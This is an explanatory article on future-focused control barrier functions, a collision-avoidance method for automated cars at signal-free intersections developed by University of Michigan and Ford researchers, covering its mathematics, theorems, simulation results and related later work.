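# Future-focused control barrier functions: the Michigan–Ford method for collision avoidance at intersections

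## The intersection problem and the Michigan–Ford project

A future-focused control barrier function is a safety rule for automated vehicles based on how close two vehicles will come if both keep their present velocities, rather than how far apart they are now. Mitchell Black and Dimitra Panagou of the University of Michigan developed it with Mrdjan Jankovic and Abhishek Sharma of the Ford Motor Company and presented it at the 2023 American Control Conference in San Diego. It is a variant of the control barrier function, a tool engineers use to keep robot arms, drones and cars out of dangerous states.

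In *Future-Focused Control Barrier Functions for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Black, Jankovic and colleagues study four cars that reach a crossroads without signals, each from a different side, with computers controlling their acceleration and steering. The controllers must prevent collisions (safety) and get every car through (liveness). It is easy to meet only one of these requirements, either by keeping every car parked or by having the controllers ignore the other cars and never wait. More than half of all fatal and injury crashes happen at intersections, according to a Federal Highway Administration figure cited in the paper.

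In some earlier proposals, a central manager tells each connected car when to enter and leave the intersection. Black and colleagues worked on the cars' controllers instead, because a controller can react when events don't follow the schedule.

### Keeping a car inside its safe set

A car's state is the list of numbers that describe it at one instant. In this work there are five: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and slip angle (the angle between the way the car points and the way it actually moves). A barrier function, usually written h, turns the state into a single number that is zero or more when the car is safe and negative when it is not. The simplest one in the paper handles the speed limit:

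h = (v_max − v) · v

Here v is the car's speed and v_max is the speed limit. If the limit is 10 metres per second, h is positive at speeds between 0 and 10, zero at 0 and 10, and negative if the car exceeds the limit or reverses. The safe set contains every state where h is zero or more, and its boundary contains those where h is exactly zero.

That settles what counts as safe at one instant. Over time the requirement is that a car which starts in the safe set never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. Nagumo's theorem gives the exact condition for it: whenever the state is on the boundary, h must not be falling. (The theorem assumes that the equations of motion have a single solution from each starting state.) Taken alone, this would let a car accelerate hard right up to the limit, so long as it stopped accelerating the moment it got there. Control barrier functions spread the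 correction out by imposing a condition inside the safe set too:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The engineer chooses α, which must be zero when h is zero and increase with h. This means h can fall quickly deep inside the safe set, but it must fall more slowly near the boundary and must not fall at all on the boundary.

With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the inequality for the speed limit permits an acceleration of up to about 2.7 metres per second squared at 8 metres per second, about 1.1 at 9, and none at 10. It also rules out reversing from a standstill.

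Strictly speaking, h is a control barrier function only if, at every state in question, at least one available action satisfies the inequality. Proving this is often the hard part. Black (2023) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Toward Safe Control under Uncertainty*, that limits on braking and steering make it harder, as does a second constraint.

Something still has to drive the car. A nominal controller steers each vehicle towards its goal without regard to collisions; Black and colleagues use a standard method for following a planned path, the linear-quadratic regulator. Then, at every time step, a small optimisation known as a quadratic program compares the nominal action u₀ with the actions that the barriers permit, and picks the permitted action u that minimises

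½ ‖u − u₀‖²

which is half the squared size of the change. If the nominal controller requests 2 metres per second squared at a speed of 8, the request goes through untouched. At a speed of 9 the program cuts it to about 1.1. Black accordingly describes the barrier function as a filter on control inputs.

The calculation is fast because dh/dt is the sum of a term that does not depend on the action u and a term proportional to u. Each barrier is therefore a linear inequality in u, and computers can minimize a squared quantity under linear constraints very efficiently.

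Several barriers can go into the same program. With four cars, there are four speed constraints and six collision constraints, one for each pair of cars. If the cars communicate, one computation can choose all four actions together (centralised control). A car that does not share its intended actions must solve its own program, using what it can observe of the others (decentralised control). Either way, the constraints can conflict so that no action satisfies all of them, which makes the program infeasible.

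### Why present distance is a short-sighted measure

For collisions, the usual choice is a barrier that compares the distance between two cars with a safe distance. With the cars' centres at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the present-distance barrier is

h₀ = (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² − (2R)²

where R is a safe radius around each car. The function is zero when the two circles touch and negative when they overlap.

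Suppose that R is 1 metre, and that two cars on roads at right angles are each 12 metres from the middle of the crossing and moving at 6 metres per second, so both will reach it in two seconds. The squared distance between them is 288, so h₀ is 284, and it is falling at 288 per second. With α(h₀) = 10h₀, as in the team's simulations, the inequality allows h₀ to fall at 2,840 per second, nearly ten times as fast, so both cars carry on. The inequality first fails when each car is about 2.1 metres from the middle, some 0.12 seconds before the circles touch. A car braking at 9.81 metres per second squared, the limit in the simulations, needs 1.8 metres to stop from that speed, but the circles will touch after only 0.7 metres. The future-focused barrier would show the danger from the start, because it measures the predicted closest approach, which is zero for these two cars.

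The example is harsher than engineering practice because engineers normally modify h₀ before using it. The rate at which a distance changes depends on the cars' velocities, while the pedals act on acceleration, so the inequality on h₀ contains no variable that the quadratic program can adjust. The standard fix is to differentiate the barrier a second time, so that acceleration appears, and use the result to build a stricter barrier whose safe set lies inside the original one. The conference paper does not describe the fix, if any, used in its present-distance benchmark. Anyone reproducing the comparison would need this detail.

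Even after such a repair, the underlying measure of danger is still based on where the cars are now. Control engineers call such barriers myopic. The quadratic program finds the best action for the present instant, but a series of these actions isn't guaranteed to be good overall. Black gives the example of a vehicle that swerves violently just before it would hit an obstacle, when a gentle change of course much earlier would have avoided it. The late manoeuvre is inefficient and may also be more dangerous.

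Myopia can also undermine liveness at a crossing. If the four cars arrive at about the same time, each nominal controller directs its car into the middle, while the pairwise constraints prevent the cars from closing in on one another. Once they are near enough, the permitted action closest to the nominal one may be to stand still. At the next time step the positions are the same, so the program returns the same answer. The result is a deadlock in which all four cars are safe but wait indefinitely.

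One established remedy is model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions over a future time window, carries out the first, and then plans again. This requires more computation, because each optimisation grows with the length of the window, and the nonlinear dynamics of real vehicles make it harder still. The Michigan–Ford team wanted some of that foresight while solving only a single quadratic program, so they kept the program and replaced the barrier function.

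### The collaboration and the growth of the paper

Black and Panagou give addresses at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, and Jankovic and Sharma at Ford Research and Advanced Engineering in Dearborn. The paper cites Jankovic's earlier work, including a 2018 article on barrier functions for systems under disturbance and two 2021 papers he wrote with M. Santillo, one of them on obstacles that do not communicate. Both 2021 papers are cited for the present-distance barrier, so Jankovic had helped develop the method that the new one was meant to improve on.

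The paper acknowledges support from Ford and from the National Science Foundation, under award 1931982. CPS-VO's *Data-Driven Modeling and Preview-Based Control for Cyber-Physical System Safety*, the award's public abstract, describes a project that ran from January 2020 to December 2024 with Necmiye Ozay of the University of Michigan as lead investigator. Its purpose was to design provably safe controllers that use "preview information", meaning any forecast of what lies ahead, whether from a camera, a map or a learned model of other road users. The main application was driver assistance in connected vehicles, and the plan covered both cooperative and non-cooperative agents. A barrier function that includes a prediction fits that description well, although this one uses about the simplest prediction available, that everyone continues in a straight line at constant speed.

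The NSF grant funded a much wider programme than this one method. It was worth $1.2 million, shared among investigators at Michigan, Riverside and Arizona State University, according to UC Riverside's *Oymak and collaborators received NSF grant on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). A later project poster by Ozay, Panagou and colleagues lists the future-focused paper as one of six selected publications, alongside work on drones and on transformers, the neural networks behind language models. The poster also lists Black among the graduate researchers.

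Black's dissertation, which Panagou supervised, devotes its second chapter to the method. In the acknowledgements, Black calls Jankovic and Sharma "instrumental in the development of another major result" that he used in several of his case studies, and the chapter opens by acknowledging them as co-authors. This is good evidence that Ford's engineers did technical work as well as bringing in money, but it does not show who contributed which idea.

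The paper changed considerably between its first and last versions. The preprint of March 2022 covered only communicating vehicles under centralised control. It already contained the future-focused barrier, a relaxed form of it, and all the simulated crossings, with the same results as the conference paper. Its list of future work began with vehicles that do not communicate. A revision in October 2022 added the decentralised controller for these vehicles and a laboratory test in which five small rovers drove through a crossing without communicating. The conference version followed at the meeting of 31 May to 2 June 2023.

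The preprint called the relaxed function a "relaxed-virtual" barrier, and plots in the conference paper still use the abbreviation RV-CBF, though the text now says "relaxed future-focused". More importantly for interpreting the evidence, the simulation statistics come from the original study of communicating cars, while the rovers belong to an extension that the authors added seven months later.

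### Ford in Ann Arbor, and what came afterwards

Ford and the university had already been working together for many years. The University Record (2016) reported nearly 200 joint research projects over the previous decade, and a plan for Ford to pay for an extra floor on the university's new robotics building and lease it for its own researchers. A dozen Ford researchers were to move to the campus by the end of that year, according to Automotive Fleet's *Ford, U-M Team on Self-Driving Cars* (2016). The building opened in March 2021, a year before the first preprint, and University of Michigan's *Michigan, Ford open world-class robotics complex* reports 100 Ford researchers and engineers on the fourth floor, including members of the autonomous-vehicle team. This history makes a joint paper unsurprising, but it does not show that the paper came out of the building, and the Dearborn address of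 both Ford authors does not suggest that it did.

Black interned at another carmaker, Toyota Motor North America, in the summer of 2022, and after his doctorate he joined its research and development arm in Ann Arbor. There he helped write a free software toolbox for designing barrier-function controllers. *CBFkit* (Black, Fainekos and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the toolbox on Toyota's Human Support Robot, in simulation and on the physical machine. A user supplies the equations of motion and a barrier function. The software works out the derivatives, differentiates a second time where a barrier such as h₀ needs it, and in the published examples solves the quadratic program in a few milliseconds. The paper cites the future-focused work as an example of predictive control with barrier functions and as a model for its own quadratic programs. This is a modest influence, and the toolbox's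 demonstrations involve robots rather than road junctions.

A follow-up from the Toyota group, *Model Predictive Path Integral Methods with Reach-Avoid Tasks and Control Barrier Functions* (2024), paired the toolbox with a predictive planner. The planner makes the predictions and the barrier function goes back to filtering commands, whereas the Michigan–Ford method builds the forecast into the barrier function itself.

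Panagou stayed at Michigan, where she has been a professor of robotics since 2026. Her profile at the university's Automotive Research Center, *Dimitra Panagou*, lists Ford, Toyota Motor North America and Amazon among the companies that have funded her research.

The conference paper and the later project poster describe tests only in simulation and on laboratory rovers, with no trial in a Ford vehicle. This leaves open whether Ford has used the method since, because research papers often leave out a carmaker's in-house work.

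## How the function predicts a collision, and what is proved

The future-focused barrier needs two quantities for each pair of cars: where one is relative to the other, and how fast that is changing. Let ξ be the first car's position minus the second's, and ν its velocity minus the second's. Under the zero-acceleration policy (the assumption that every car keeps its present velocity) the relative position τ seconds from now will be ξ + ντ. The squared distance between the cars will then be

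|ξ + ντ|² = |ξ|² + 2τ(ξ·ν) + τ²|ν|²

The dot product ξ·ν is negative while the cars are closing in on each other. As a function of τ, the squared distance is a parabola that opens upwards, and its lowest point is the closest approach. Setting the slope to zero gives the time at which that happens:

τ* = −(ξ·ν) / |ν|²

Black and colleagues then put the predicted closest distance where the present-distance barrier has the current one:

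h_ff = |ξ + ντ*|² − (2R)²

This is negative when the safety circles around the two cars would overlap at their closest approach.

Because each predicted path is a straight line, the formulas cover the pair's whole future motion without step-by-step simulation. Looking 50 seconds ahead takes no more computation than looking 5 seconds ahead. Steady speed is also a reasonable guess about what a car will do next, because many controllers are designed to use the smallest acceleration needed.

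The raw value of τ* can misbehave, though. It is negative when the cars are moving apart, since their closest approach is already in the past. It can become enormous when their velocities are nearly equal, and it doesn't exist when they are identical. The team therefore adds a tiny positive number to |ν|² and replaces τ* with a limited time τ, which stays between zero and the look-ahead horizon T:

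τ = τ*·K₀(τ*) + (T − τ*)·K_T(τ*)

K_d(s) = ½ + ½ tanh(1000(s − d))

Each K is a smoothed switch that goes from 0 to 1 as s passes d. When τ* is below zero, both switches are off and τ is zero. When τ* is between zero and T, only the first is on, so τ equals τ*. When τ* is above T, both are on and the terms add up to T. A plain cut-off would also keep τ between zero and T, but it would have corners, and the quadratic program needs a barrier whose rate of change is always defined.

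The future-focused barrier is the same as the present-distance barrier when two cars are moving apart. If their closest approach is more than T seconds away, it uses the distance predicted for T seconds from now.

Using velocity also avoids a second differentiation. While the cars are closing, h_ff depends on their velocities, so its first derivative already contains the accelerations that the program can adjust. With h₀, those accelerations appear only in the second derivative.

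### Two cars with a narrow gap

Suppose that R is 1 metre. Car A is 12 metres west of the crossing and heading east. Car B is 14 metres south of it and heading north. Both are moving at 6 metres per second. Then ξ = (−12, 14) and ν = (6, −6), so ξ·ν is −156 and |ν|² is 72. The closest approach is 2.17 seconds away. By then A will be 1 metre past the crossing and B 1 metre short of it, so their centres will be 1.41 metres apart. The safe distance is 2 metres, so h_ff is 2 − 4 = −2, although the present-distance barrier is 336, well above zero.

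The derivative shows what each car can do about it. While τ* is inside the horizon and both cars are driving straight,

dh_ff/dt = 2τ*(ξ + ντ*)·(a_A − a_B)

where a_A and a_B are the cars' accelerations as vectors. In the example, h_ff rises by about 4.3 per second for each metre per second squared by which A accelerates, and by the same amount for each by which B brakes. If A brakes or B accelerates, it falls at that rate. If neither does anything it stays where it is, because the prediction is coming true.

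With the setting from the team's simulations, α(h) = 10h, the inequality requires h_ff to rise at 20 per second. If both nominal controllers command constant speed, the smallest change that achieves this is for A to accelerate at 2.3 metres per second squared and B to decelerate at the same rate. The car that would arrive first goes first because of the geometry alone, without a programmed right-of-way rule.

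### From a warning to a usable constraint

A negative h_ff means that the cars will come too close if both carry on as they are, though they may still be able to avoid a collision. Black and colleagues call the line h_ff = 0 a virtual barrier, as opposed to the physical barrier h₀ = 0, where the safety circles touch. Two cars that are 18 metres apart, as in the example, still have time to avoid each other, so a controller that reacts at once may be stricter than necessary.

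The relaxed future-focused barrier adds an allowance for the distance that still separates the cars:

H = h_ff + k₀h₀

The simulations use the gain k₀ = 0.1·max(τ − 1, 0.001), where τ is the limited time of closest approach. In the example k₀ is about 0.117, so H is −2 + 39.2, or about 37, and the state is allowed. If both cars then keep their speed, the allowance shrinks quickly:

| Time elapsed (s) | Distance apart (m) | h_ff | h₀ | k₀ | H |
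|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | −2 | 336 | 0.117 | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 14.2 | −2 | 198 | 0.067 | 11.2 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | −2 | 96 | 0.017 | −0.4 |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | −2 | 30 | 0.0001 | −2.0 |

The cars therefore have a little under a second in which the conflict may resolve without intervention, for example because one of them was going to slow down anyway. The controller has to act before H reaches zero. In the last second before closest approach, the allowance is almost zero and H nearly equals h_ff.

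A later paper, *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026), also uses two layers of safety. A single constraint defines both an outer layer, which a system should respect but may breach in an emergency, and a failsafe layer, which it must never breach. Their outer layer is a margin around a wall, so a breach means something has gone wrong, whereas cars at a crossing breach the virtual barrier from far away as part of normal driving.

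### The two theorems

Theorem 1 in the conference paper states that h_ff has a continuous derivative for all bounded states, as any control barrier function must, and that h_ff is never greater than h₀ as long as τ is at most 2τ*. The second result holds because the squared distance follows a parabola, falling from its present value until τ* and returning to that value at 2τ*, so it is lower anywhere in between. The smooth limiting keeps τ within that range whenever the closest approach lies ahead.

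The paper does not show that there is always an available action that satisfies the barrier inequality, so it does not prove that h_ff is a control barrier function.

Theorem 2 is the safety result for the relaxed barrier. If two vehicles start with H at zero or more, and always have control actions that stop H from falling when it is zero, then h₀ never becomes negative, so the vehicles do not collide.

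The proof concerns the moment when the safety circles just touch. At that moment h₀ is zero, so the allowance is zero and H equals h_ff. If the cars were still getting closer, their closest approach would be in the future and at a smaller distance, so h_ff, and therefore H, would be negative. A controller that keeps H from going negative therefore ensures that the cars are not getting closer when the circles touch, so the circles can't overlap.

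The theorem does not require the prediction to come true. It concerns the vehicles' actual motion, and the controller recalculates the closest approach at every time step. A bad forecast may lead to needless braking or to a program with no solution, but the cars stay apart as long as the controller keeps H at zero or more.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The paper assumes that no two cars start on a collision course, meaning that none would collide within the look-ahead horizon if all kept their velocities. The two cars in the example break this assumption when the horizon is 5 seconds. A longer horizon rules out more starting positions. Black writes that this restriction was one reason for the relaxed barrier, for which Theorem 2 requires only that H start at zero or more.

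Without the assumption, the quadratic program in the unrelaxed version may have no solution. Suppose both cars are 12 metres from the middle and moving at 6 metres per second, so that the predicted gap is zero. The factor ξ + ντ* in the derivative is also zero, and no acceleration by either car has any immediate effect on h_ff. But h_ff is −4, so the inequality requires it to rise, and the program has no solution. This can't happen inside the safe set of h_ff, where the predicted gap is always at least 2R.

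A more serious limit is that Theorem 2 applies only when suitable actions exist, and braking limits and competing constraints can rule them all out. Black and colleagues do not prove that the program stays feasible, leaving that to future work.

For cars driving straight, the formulas show that the program always has a solution if every pair has h_ff at zero or more and a closest approach inside the horizon. Coasting is one such solution, because it leaves every h_ff unchanged (apart from a tiny error due to the smoothing) and satisfies the speed constraints and acceleration limits. With the relaxed barrier, coasting is no longer guaranteed to work. That barrier lets cars remain on a collision course for a while, during which coasting makes H fall. No theorem shows that the brakes will always be strong enough when H reaches zero, so the evidence that they are comes from simulation.

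The controller in the simulations also differs slightly from the one Theorem 2 covers. The theorem adds a fixed, increasing function of h₀ to h_ff, but in the simulations the gain k₀ also varies with τ. The core of the proof still holds, because the allowance is zero at the physical boundary for any finite gain. If the circles overlapped, h_ff and k₀h₀ would both be negative for any positive gain, and so would H. But the rate of change of H now includes the rate of change of k₀, which is undefined at τ = 1.001 seconds because k₀ has a corner there. The paper does not discuss either point. Both look fixable, for instance with another smoothed switch.

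### Cars that turn

The straight-line forecast is wrong for a turning car. After two seconds, a car turning with a radius of 8 metres at 6 metres per second is more than 8 metres from its predicted position. In the simulations, turning made the program infeasible in some trials with the unrelaxed barrier.

In the vehicle model, a turning car whose controls are left alone keeps a constant slip angle, so its heading keeps changing at a constant rate and it moves in a circle. Black's dissertation extends the method to account for this. It adds the effect of the turning cars' sideways acceleration to ξ + ντ and searches numerically for the time at which the resulting distance is smallest, taking the earliest if there is more than one. The printed formula integrates the acceleration only once, which gives a velocity rather than a distance, so an implementation should integrate twice.

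The extension gives up the closed formula that makes the original quick to compute. It also helps only once a turn has begun, since a car about to turn left with its wheels still straight looks like one that will go straight across the junction. Black includes the extension "for completeness", and none of his simulations use it.

### Other ways of looking ahead

The future-focused barrier is related to an older method, the backup control barrier function. In that method, the engineer specifies an emergency manoeuvre, such as proportional braking, and the controller simulates it from the current state. An action is acceptable only if the manoeuvre would still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. The simulation takes longer as the horizon grows, but the method can respect the limits of the brakes because the vehicle is able to carry out the manoeuvre. Black and colleagues similarly say that their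 future-focused barrier keeps constant velocity available as a safe fallback.

Panagou's laboratory developed a second related method in parallel with the future-focused barrier. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Online Safety Critical Control* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) lets the engineer choose any nominal path, including an unsafe one. The controller follows the path forward in time and calculates where it is most dangerous and when it first becomes unsafe. The barrier combines the two, so that a distant danger counts for less. This method handles curved paths and general equations of motion, but usually requires more computation. Like the future-focused barrier, it does not guarantee that the required action is within the vehicle's limits.

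The Michigan–Ford barrier relaxes its constraint mainly according to how far apart the vehicles are now, while Breeden and Panagou relax theirs according to the time left until the path becomes unsafe. They argue that time is the better measure when safety changes rapidly along the path. Their main example is satellites, which can be very far apart and still have little time left.

*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, a later tutorial from the same laboratory (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023), renames the general method a "bird's eye" barrier function, because other researchers mostly use "predictive" for backup barrier functions. It notes that the derivatives are simpler when current distance replaces remaining time, as in the future-focused work.

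The tutorial also tests two cars, each fixed in its lane, that meet at a crossing. With a present-distance barrier, after the usual second differentiation, both cars stopped and neither got through. With the bird's eye barrier, one car slowed down, the other sped up, and both crossed, much as they did under nonlinear model predictive control. Each control decision took 1.1 milliseconds on average with the present-distance barrier, 6.1 with the bird's eye barrier and 400 with model predictive control. Because the test covers only one scenario and uses a related method, it supports the general idea of looking ahead but tells us little about the future-focused formula. Garg and colleagues call meeting their theorem's smoothness conditions a "nontrivial challenge" that they are still studying.

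### Constant-velocity barriers since 2023

Other researchers have continued to build barriers on the constant-velocity assumption, mostly using velocity obstacles or collision cones. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would make a vehicle hit a moving obstacle if both kept their velocities constant. A collision cone expresses the same condition as a range of directions for the relative velocity. With an unlimited horizon, the future-focused barrier divides safe from unsafe states exactly where a collision cone does, because the relative velocity points into the cone exactly when the predicted closest approach is too close. Away from that boundary, the functions differ and the controllers react differently.

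*Dynamic Collision Avoidance Using Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) belongs to this family. Its formulation limits both the size of the control inputs and how quickly they can change. The rate limit matters for a real vehicle because a brake does not reach full force in a hundredth of a second.

The newest work goes further on feasibility than the Michigan–Ford paper. *SC3BF* (2026), which uses a shifted version of the collision cone, proves that for any limits on the vehicle's inputs and any limit on the obstacle's speed, the designer can choose two parameters so that the program has a solution at every state in the safe set. The relaxed barrier lacks this kind of result. However, the proof concerns a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and does not settle whether a solution exists when one program combines several cars' constraints.

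Black, now at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, has moved away from assuming constant velocity. In *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) object that other agents are not always neutral moving objects. They measure danger by the shortest time in which another agent could cause a collision by accelerating as hard as it can towards a vehicle that does not react. A neural network approximates this time, because calculating it exactly would require simulating the full motion. The controller is again a quadratic program, and the method guarantees a lower bound on the probability of staying collision-free.

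Barthel Sorensen and colleagues say the future-focused barrier guarantees safety over arbitrarily long horizons. This summary is generous because it omits that the long horizon applies to motion at constant velocity and that the program must stay feasible. In simulation, their own method held off faster pursuers better than a distance-based barrier did. They did not test it at a road junction, where treating every approaching car as a pursuer would probably slow traffic greatly.

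## Simulated crossings by four communicating vehicles

All four cars in these simulations communicate, and one central quadratic program sets all their accelerations. At every time step, the program uses each car's exact state and the command from its nominal controller. The results are therefore evidence only about centralised control.

Black and colleagues compared three versions of the program that differed only in the collision barrier, which was present-distance, future-focused or relaxed future-focused. They ran each version 1,000 times with all four cars going straight and 1,000 times with one car turning left. Each car started 7 to 17 metres from the crossing at a speed of 3 to 9 metres per second, with both values chosen at random. The speed limit was 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), and the program recalculated every hundredth of a second.

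The program controlled only acceleration and braking. The nominal controllers steered directly, so a car could avoid a collision by speeding up or slowing down but not by swerving. Acceleration and braking were each limited to 9.81 metres per second squared. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a later simulation study, limits braking to 6 metres per second squared and acceleration to 3. The difference may matter because a future-focused barrier often resolves a conflict by sending one car ahead.

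### Results

A trial succeeded if all four cars left the crossing at their intended exits. It was feasible if the program had a solution at every step, and unsafe if the safety circles of any two cars ever overlapped. A deadlock occurred if all the cars stopped and stayed still for three seconds. The average time is the time at which the last car reached its exit, averaged over successful trials only.

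| Study | Barrier | Success | Feasible | Deadlock | Unsafe | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All straight | Present-distance | 65.3% | 100% | 34.7% | 0 | 5.67 |
| All straight | Future-focused | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 3.45 |
| All straight | Relaxed future-focused | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 3.21 |
| One left turn | Present-distance | 68.9% | 100% | 31.1% | 0 | 7.75 |
| One left turn | Future-focused | 96.3% | 96.3% | 0 | 0 | 5.33 |
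| One left turn | Relaxed future-focused | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 4.91 |

The present-distance barrier was safe in every trial, but about a third of its trials ended in deadlock, its only failures. The new barriers therefore improved liveness rather than safety. The relaxed barrier got every car through in both studies and was 7 to 8% faster than the unrelaxed one.

The average times probably understate the advantage over the present-distance barrier, because that barrier's average excludes the trials in which no vehicle got through, and the remaining trials were likely easier. The unrelaxed barrier's average in the turning study has the same problem, but it excludes only 37 trials.

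Surprisingly, the present-distance barrier did slightly better when one car had to turn, but the difference of 36 successes in 1,000 is small enough to be chance.

### A deadlock and a false alarm

The team plotted one failure of each kind. In trial 582 of the straight study, which used the present-distance barrier, all four cars stopped near the middle of the intersection. The plot shows them 6.3 seconds after the start, almost three seconds after the last car would have left in an average trial with the future-focused barrier.

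In trial 137 of the turning study, the future-focused program had no solution about 1.6 seconds after the start, just as one car began its left turn and while the other car involved was still far away. This happened because the straight-line forecast swings round with the turning car. When a car rounds a bend of 8 metres' radius at 6 metres per second, its heading changes by 43 degrees every second, and the position forecast for two seconds ahead sweeps sideways at about 9 metres per second. If the sweep passes close to another car's forecast position, the predicted gap shrinks sharply while the real gap hardly changes. Braking or accelerating moves the forecast position backwards or forwards along the car's line of travel but does not stop the sweep, and the program cannot control the steering.

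The paper does not report what the cars did after the program failed. A real car would need a fallback at that point, such as emergency braking. So the zero in the unsafe column does not show that these 37 trials would have ended safely.

The relaxed barrier's forecast also ignores turning, but its allowance for current distance prevents false alarms between cars that are far apart. Its perfect feasibility score is only an observed result, whereas *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) offers a guarantee of feasibility for a different kind of predictive barrier. That method adds a prediction to an existing barrier function so that an action within the system's limits always exists. The more complex of the paper's two examples comes from aerospace.

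### How hard the test was

The conference paper says the team screened out random starts that broke its assumption that no two cars begin on a collision course, and Black writes in his dissertation that such trials "were removed from the study". The preprint by Black and colleagues doesn't mention the screening, but its figures are identical, so the screening presumably applied there too, and anyone who read only the preprint would think the test was harder than it was.

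The screening probably removed many of the random starts. The paper does not give the safe radius R used in the simulations, but if it was 1 metre, roughly a third of random pairs on crossing roads would start on a collision course. Each trial has four such pairs, so most random starts would fail the screening.

In the straight study, a controller that only held each car at its starting speed would have succeeded in nearly every trial. It would often have been slow, since a car starting 17 metres away at 3 metres per second takes almost six seconds to reach the crossing. Conflicts arose only when the controllers changed the cars' speeds, so the future-focused barrier had to preserve an arrangement that already worked while the nominal controllers drove the cars forward. The formulas for straight driving already suggest that the barrier's program should stay feasible from such a start. The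 perfect score is therefore a useful check on the implementation, but not very surprising.

The present-distance barrier deadlocked in a third of trials where the cars could simply have driven on, but it had no tie-breaking rule. Engineers have long used such rules to resolve standoffs, for example by having every robot move clockwise. The comparison doesn't show how much of the new barriers' advantage would remain if the present-distance barrier had one.

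The turning study is a better test because the screening, which assumes that everyone goes straight, does not ensure that the turning car's actual path is clear. The relaxed barrier's 1,000 successes in this study are the strongest result in the simulations.

Even so, 1,000 trials without a collision do not prove that collisions are impossible. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or one crossing in 330. At a junction that handles 1,000 cars an hour in groups of four, that rate would mean a collision about every 80 minutes. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but 1,000 trials cannot establish that. The bound also applies only to the sampled starting distances and speeds that remained after screening.

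The simulation also lacked several sources of error that a real junction would have. It had no sensor noise, communication delay or pedestrians, and the cars moved according to the same equations that the controller used to predict their motion.

The simulations also leave out some obvious competitors: model predictive control, Breeden and Panagou's predictive barrier, and Ford's earlier decentralised policies. The paper reports no computing times for its own program. The results show that the new barriers beat a short-sighted one, but not how they compare with other methods that look ahead.

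### Deadlock in later studies

A controller that looks ahead can still deadlock. In *LIVENET*, Gouru, Lakkoju and colleagues (2024) simulated two small robots at a crossing with room for only one. A model predictive controller with barrier functions deadlocked in all 50 runs. The team's own controller, a neural network that ends in a quadratic program, got both robots through in 11.6 seconds without a collision. The reported times are identical to the nearest tenth of a second, so the 50 runs were probably nearly the same, which makes them much weaker evidence than 50 runs from random starts.

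LiveNet has a separate barrier for liveness. It calculates when each robot will reach the point where their paths cross if both keep their present speed and heading. The robot due first must stay first, so the other has to slow down if the gap between their arrival times gets too small. This applies the Michigan–Ford forecast to arrival times instead of distances and makes the crossing order explicit.

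In a harder test, Gouru and colleagues varied the starting positions, headings, speeds and goals in a doorway scenario. LiveNet solved 25 of the 28 variations, while SMG-CBF, an older predictive controller that also has a liveness barrier, solved 16. At the crossing, SMG-CBF had taken 12.2 seconds, almost as quick as LiveNet, but it needed about 17 times as long to compute each control decision. All of these tests involved only two robots, and the team had not yet tried LiveNet on real ones.

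Perfect ties are especially awkward because nothing in the geometry determines which vehicle should go first. The Michigan–Ford screening excludes ties between moving cars on crossing roads, since two cars due in the middle at the same moment are on a collision course. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) starts from a tie, with two robots each 30 metres from the middle of a conflict zone and the same target speed of 3 metres per second. Each robot has a numerical yield preference, and when the preferences are unequal, one robot holds back early on. The difference between their commands shrinks once they have settled at different speeds. The quadratic program takes 1.4 milliseconds on average on a laptop. However, someone has to assign the preferences, which is easy for a fleet with one owner but harder for strangers at a crossroads.

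Jankovic, who co-wrote the future-focused paper at Ford, has since worked on a method that needs no such ranking. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) describes cars that negotiate as they merge onto a highway. Each car computes its own action and corrects it when the cars' plans disagree. Deshpande and Jankovic report no gridlock, which they attribute to instability in the combined system. In effect, small differences between the cars grow, so a standoff can't last. In randomised simulations, traffic flowed better and used less energy than under a first-in, first-out rule. The decentralised controller was also more robust than its centralised counterpart, so central control is not necessarily better. The result may not carry over to a four-way crossing, though, because a merge is a simpler conflict.

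### Mixed traffic and pedestrians

Garg and colleagues describe the future-focused barrier as a solution for "mixed traffic", meaning communicating and non-communicating vehicles together. The Michigan–Ford team tested the two kinds of vehicle only separately.

Other researchers use "mixed traffic" for automated and human-driven cars on the same road. In *Mixed Traffic*, Tzortzoglou and Beaver (2025) simulated this at a junction with traffic lights and 5,000 vehicles an hour, using a standard model of how people follow the car in front. The automated cars received signal timings from the lights but relied on their own sensors to track other vehicles. The average time vehicles spent in the 200-metre zone around the lights fell by about 6%, from 60.45 seconds with no automated cars to 56.66 seconds with 60% automated cars.

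The saving is smaller than the effect of one tuning parameter. When Tzortzoglou and Beaver changed how strongly the automated cars accelerate towards their desired speed, the average ranged from 64.86 to 55.49 seconds. They also prove that their controller always has an allowed action, though the traffic lights make this easier because they set the order of crossing, and a car that can't make one green phase can wait for a later one. At a crossing without signals, the controllers have to work out the order.

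*Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025) simulates cars that encounter pedestrians. When a car detects someone stepping into the road, it switches to an emergency mode, in which a barrier function keeps it out of an ellipse around the pedestrian. It also alerts the other cars, which slow down and replan. In one simulation, a car detected a pedestrian 18 metres ahead, slowed to 2.8 metres per second and steered around them. In another, a car stopped. Unlike the Michigan–Ford program, this one controls the steering as well as the pedals. The study covers only two scenarios, in which every car is connected and communication is free of noise and delay.

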